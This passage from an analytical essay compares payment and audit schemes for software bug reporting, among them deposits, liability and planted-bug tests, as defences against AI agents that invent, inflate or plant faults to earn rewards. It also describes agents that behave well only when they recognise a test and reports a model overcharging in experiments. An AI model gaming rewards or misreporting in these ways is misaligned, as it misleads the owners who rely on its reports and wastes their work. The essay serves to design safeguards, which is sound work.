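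Chen and colleagues found no sign that separation reduced the quality of care in Taiwan. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure did not take their medicine more regularly or have fewer preventable complications when the clinic had its own pharmacy. Software may be different, because an agent that has traced a fault to its cause has often done much of the repair. A test that reproduces the fault passes on some of that knowledge, so the proof requirement also reduces the work that a separate repair agent has to repeat.

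### Paying nothing, or paying a fixed amount

Each of the three agents still needs a payment rule. The simplest is to pay nothing for reports, which removes the financial gain from all three forms of the failure. Invented reports became rare at curl after the bounty ended, although better AI tools probably explain much of this. Reporters continued to exaggerate. Nextcloud also stopped paying, but heise online's *Due to AI* reports that it still credits people publicly for valid reports. It accepts only reports that people have checked themselves and can support with screenshots. Public credit encourages honest work, but it still gives people a reason to exaggerate.

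Unpaid programmes may lose good researchers. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that researchers tended to move on to newly launched ones. The rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is time since launch, so the rate in week 32 was about a quarter of that in week 1. The number of bugs found also rose faster than the number of researchers, perhaps because each brought different skills. The data end in early 2016, when people did most of the searching, and they don't show what happens when a programme stops paying.

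With flat pay, a finder receives the same amount for a week's search whether it reports ten faults or none. It gains nothing by inventing faults or by searching hard, so the owner needs another way to check its effort. A contractor on a fixed salary may still have a motive to cause problems, because the contract may continue only while the client needs repairs. Siemens kept calling on David Tinley to fix its spreadsheets while his own logic bombs were making them fail.

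### Paying for working software

The owners could instead pay for the final state of the shop, for example 100 dollars for each day it charges customers correctly. An agent that breaks the delivery rule on Monday and repairs it on Wednesday would lose 200 dollars. Invented and inflated reports would earn nothing because they don't make the shop work better.

Someone has to measure the final state, and the agent must not be able to influence the measurement. If the owners check 100 random orders a day, and 2 percent of all orders are for exactly 50 euros, they have an 87 percent chance of seeing the wrong delivery charge on those orders on the first day. But this method would miss a security flaw that no one has exploited yet, because it has no effect on orders. An agent that earns the daily payment also has a reason to oppose every new feature, since unchanged code rarely acquires new faults.

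A programme can pay for accepted fixes, which are easier to measure. Poireault reports that when Google suspended its open-source bounty, it suggested that researchers try its other programmes or its Patch Rewards Program. A patch reward requires a usable change as well as a complaint, so it is harder to collect with only a chatbot's description of an imaginary fault. But the change doesn't have to be a repair. One of Google's patch reward schemes pays for new plug-ins for OSV-SCALIBR, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in the outside software a program depends on.

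Paying for accepted fixes is risky when an agent has access to the code. It lets the same agent find and fix problems again, and directly rewards it for breaking something and then repairing it. The chemical plants that made extra HFC-23 did destroy it, so checking the destruction more carefully would not have removed their motive to make more. Reviewers may also accept a harmless but unnecessary patch, such as the redundant check for empty baskets. And a person who finds a serious flaw but can't program earns nothing.

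### Fees, deposits and reputation

People have often suggested that curl charge a small fee for each vulnerability report. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg argues that dropping the bounty is a better solution. Collecting money from people in many countries is complicated, and refunds and disputed payments would create more work. A fee would also deter some people who had found real problems. He did not rule out a fee for later, and in an August 2025 message to curl's mailing list he had already listed a contract or a deposit as something to try if ending the bounty didn't help enough.

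A deposit is better for honest reporters than a fee, because they get it back if the report is sound. In the earlier example of 1,000 speculative reports, a deposit of 10 dollars per report would turn the sender's gain of 9,000 dollars into a loss of 800. Since the company already holds the money, the sender can't avoid the loss by abandoning the account.

If the company keeps forfeited deposits, it gains whenever it rejects a report, so it might reject real ones. It could avoid this conflict by giving forfeited deposits to a charity and letting someone else settle disputes. Like any charge for false reports, a deposit does nothing against planted faults. It deters exaggeration only if reporters lose part of their deposit when the verifier lowers the severity. curl has not tried deposits, so its records can't show how many honest people deposits would deter.

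Reputation limits don't require any money. A programme might let a newcomer have two reports open at once and raise the limit as the verifier confirms more of their reports. Someone with 1,000 speculative reports would then need 500 accounts to submit them all at once, or would have to wait for earlier reports to close. An honest newcomer who has found three serious flaws would also have to wait before reporting the third. An agent that plants faults does well under such a rule, because every fault it plants and reports counts as confirmed. Reputation should therefore depend on where the faults came from and whether they were real.

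### Liability for later faults

Liability addresses induced problems more directly. Suppose a fixer has to repair without payment any fault that the owners trace to its work. In the earlier example, planting and repairing a fault costs the fixer 25 dollars, and an untraced fault still earns 100 dollars. If there is no other fine, planting faults becomes unprofitable only when the owners trace more than three quarters of them. A search through the version history might trace that many when the faults have a reliable test, but probably not when they cause rare crashes.

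The rule also covers accidents, so it encourages careful work. But it gives fixers a reason not to report their own mistakes, so a separate finder is needed to report them. Fixers may also avoid old, fragile code, although it often needs repair the most.

Liability doesn't stop a seller from exaggerating the problem. In the credence goods experiments, GPT-5.1 still overcharged under liability when its prompt told it to maximise its own payoff.

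### Planting a fault to encourage a search

Owners can also plant faults themselves. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes this mainly to get more people to look for real bugs. A reward for a real bug is a weak incentive if the bug may not exist or may be very hard to find. Owners can make a planted bug easy to find, so a reward for it attracts more searchers for the same money.

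In their model, each person has a private cost of searching and takes part if the expected reward exceeds it. One of their numerical examples, restated here in dollars, has two possible searchers. Each person's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 dollars. There is a 50 percent chance that a real bug exists. If it does, anyone who searches has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If both people find it, one of them is chosen at random to get the reward. Finding the bug is worth 2,000 dollars to the organiser, who can offer 500 dollars in rewards.

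| | Reward for the real bug only | With a planted bug that every searcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a person searches | $121 | $222 |
| Chance that someone finds the real bug, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Organiser's average gain after paying rewards | $88 | $111 |

The organiser can get the second result by offering about 340 dollars for the real bug and 160 for the planted one. Gersbach and colleagues suggest a split of roughly 286 and 214 dollars, but by their own formula this would attract people with costs of up to 254 dollars, which is more than the optimum. Planting a second bug would bring no further gain. If the organiser could offer more than about 941 dollars for the real bug, they would not need to plant any.

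The result depends on the assumption that anyone who pays the cost of searching has a chance of finding every bug. In practice, someone might stop searching once they find the easy one. Planted bugs are also less useful as an incentive when a search by an AI agent costs only a dollar, because the cost then deters few searchers. Gersbach and colleagues offer no data from a real programme.

The organiser also has to prove which bugs were planted. Otherwise a company could refuse the full reward for a real flaw by claiming to have planted it. The organiser can publish a digital fingerprint of the altered code before the search and reveal the code afterwards. Alternatively, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that can convince people a bug exists without revealing where it is. The proof is harder to set up for large programs, but searchers can check it before they start.

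### Testing a finder with known answers

Planted bugs may be more useful for judging the people who report bugs. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that a company first read reports from people who have also found a planted bug. They cite earlier research that found less than 25 percent of submissions to the major bounty platforms were valid, so a sign of competence would save time. Finding a planted bug would not prove honesty, since a skilled finder can also report imaginary ones.

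To measure honesty, the owners also need code that they have good reason to believe is correct. Suppose they give an agent 20 files with planted faults and 80 clean ones, first without a reward for reports and then, in a fresh session, with one. In the first round, the agent reports 16 of the faulty files and 4 of the clean ones. In the second, it reports 17 of the faulty files and 24 of the clean ones. With the reward, it made one more real finding and 20 more false ones. A larger test could show whether the difference is more than chance and would supply the comparison that the experiments on AI code reviewers lacked.

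The same method can measure exaggeration. The owners have several people rate the severity of some trivial faults, plant those faults, and compare the agent's ratings with the people's. To test whether the agent causes problems, they have to let it change a copy of the code, with and without a reward for later repairs, and count the faults it introduces in each case. They can check the verifier by mixing reports with known answers into its queue.

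The tests have to be large enough to catch rare behaviour. If an agent invents faults in 2 percent of clean files, testing it on 80 clean files gives an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one invented fault. The tests also have to look like ordinary work, because an agent that can recognise a planted fault may behave well only during the test. Supposedly clean code may contain real faults, as Farrag discovered, so someone has to check reports that seem false before penalising the agent for them. The planted faults should go in an isolated copy of the code, so that a forgotten one can't harm a customer.

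### How the safeguards compare

In the table, "human data" means evidence from people or firms, and "AI data" means evidence from AI systems in tests or in use. "Argument" means the entry rests on reasoning alone. Some of the evidence is weak, especially the data on ending payment.

| Safeguard | Invented problems | Inflated problems | Induced problems | Honest finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on a saved copy | Rejects many (AI data) | Little help (AI data) | Exposes faults newer than the copy (argument) | May lose faults that appear rarely (AI data) |
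| Separate finder and fixer | Little help alone (argument) | Somewhat less unnecessary treatment (human data) | Stops the finder but not the fixer (argument) | Second diagnosis adds cost (argument) |
| AI model as verifier | Can remove most false alarms (AI data) | Depends on how well it judges severity (argument) | No help without version history (argument) | Dismisses some real bugs (AI data) |
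| No payment | Probably fewer (human data) | Exaggeration continues (human data) | Removes the direct gain (argument) | Some may leave (argument) |
| Flat pay | Removes the gain per report (argument) | Removes the gain per report (argument) | Motive remains if problems keep the contract alive (argument) | No reward for extra effort (argument) |
| Pay for the final state | Earns nothing (argument) | Earns nothing (argument) | Loses money if the owner notices the fault (argument) | Hidden flaws go unrewarded (argument) |
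| Pay for accepted fixes | Harder to collect (argument) | Needless fixes may pass (argument) | Rewards causing more problems (human data) | Excludes people who can't write a fix (argument) |
| Deposits | Deter weak guesses (argument) | Help only if tied to severity (argument) | No help (argument) | Deter some (argument) |
| Reputation limits | Slow down floods (argument) | Help only if severity counts (argument) | Planted faults build reputation (argument) | Newcomers wait (argument) |
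| Liability for later faults | Little help (argument) | Exaggerated bills continue (AI data) | Removes the gain if the owner can trace most faults (argument) | May avoid fragile code (argument) |
| Audit with known answers | Measures false reports (argument) | Measures exaggeration (argument) | Needs a test copy the agent can change (argument) | Lets them show they are reliable (argument) |
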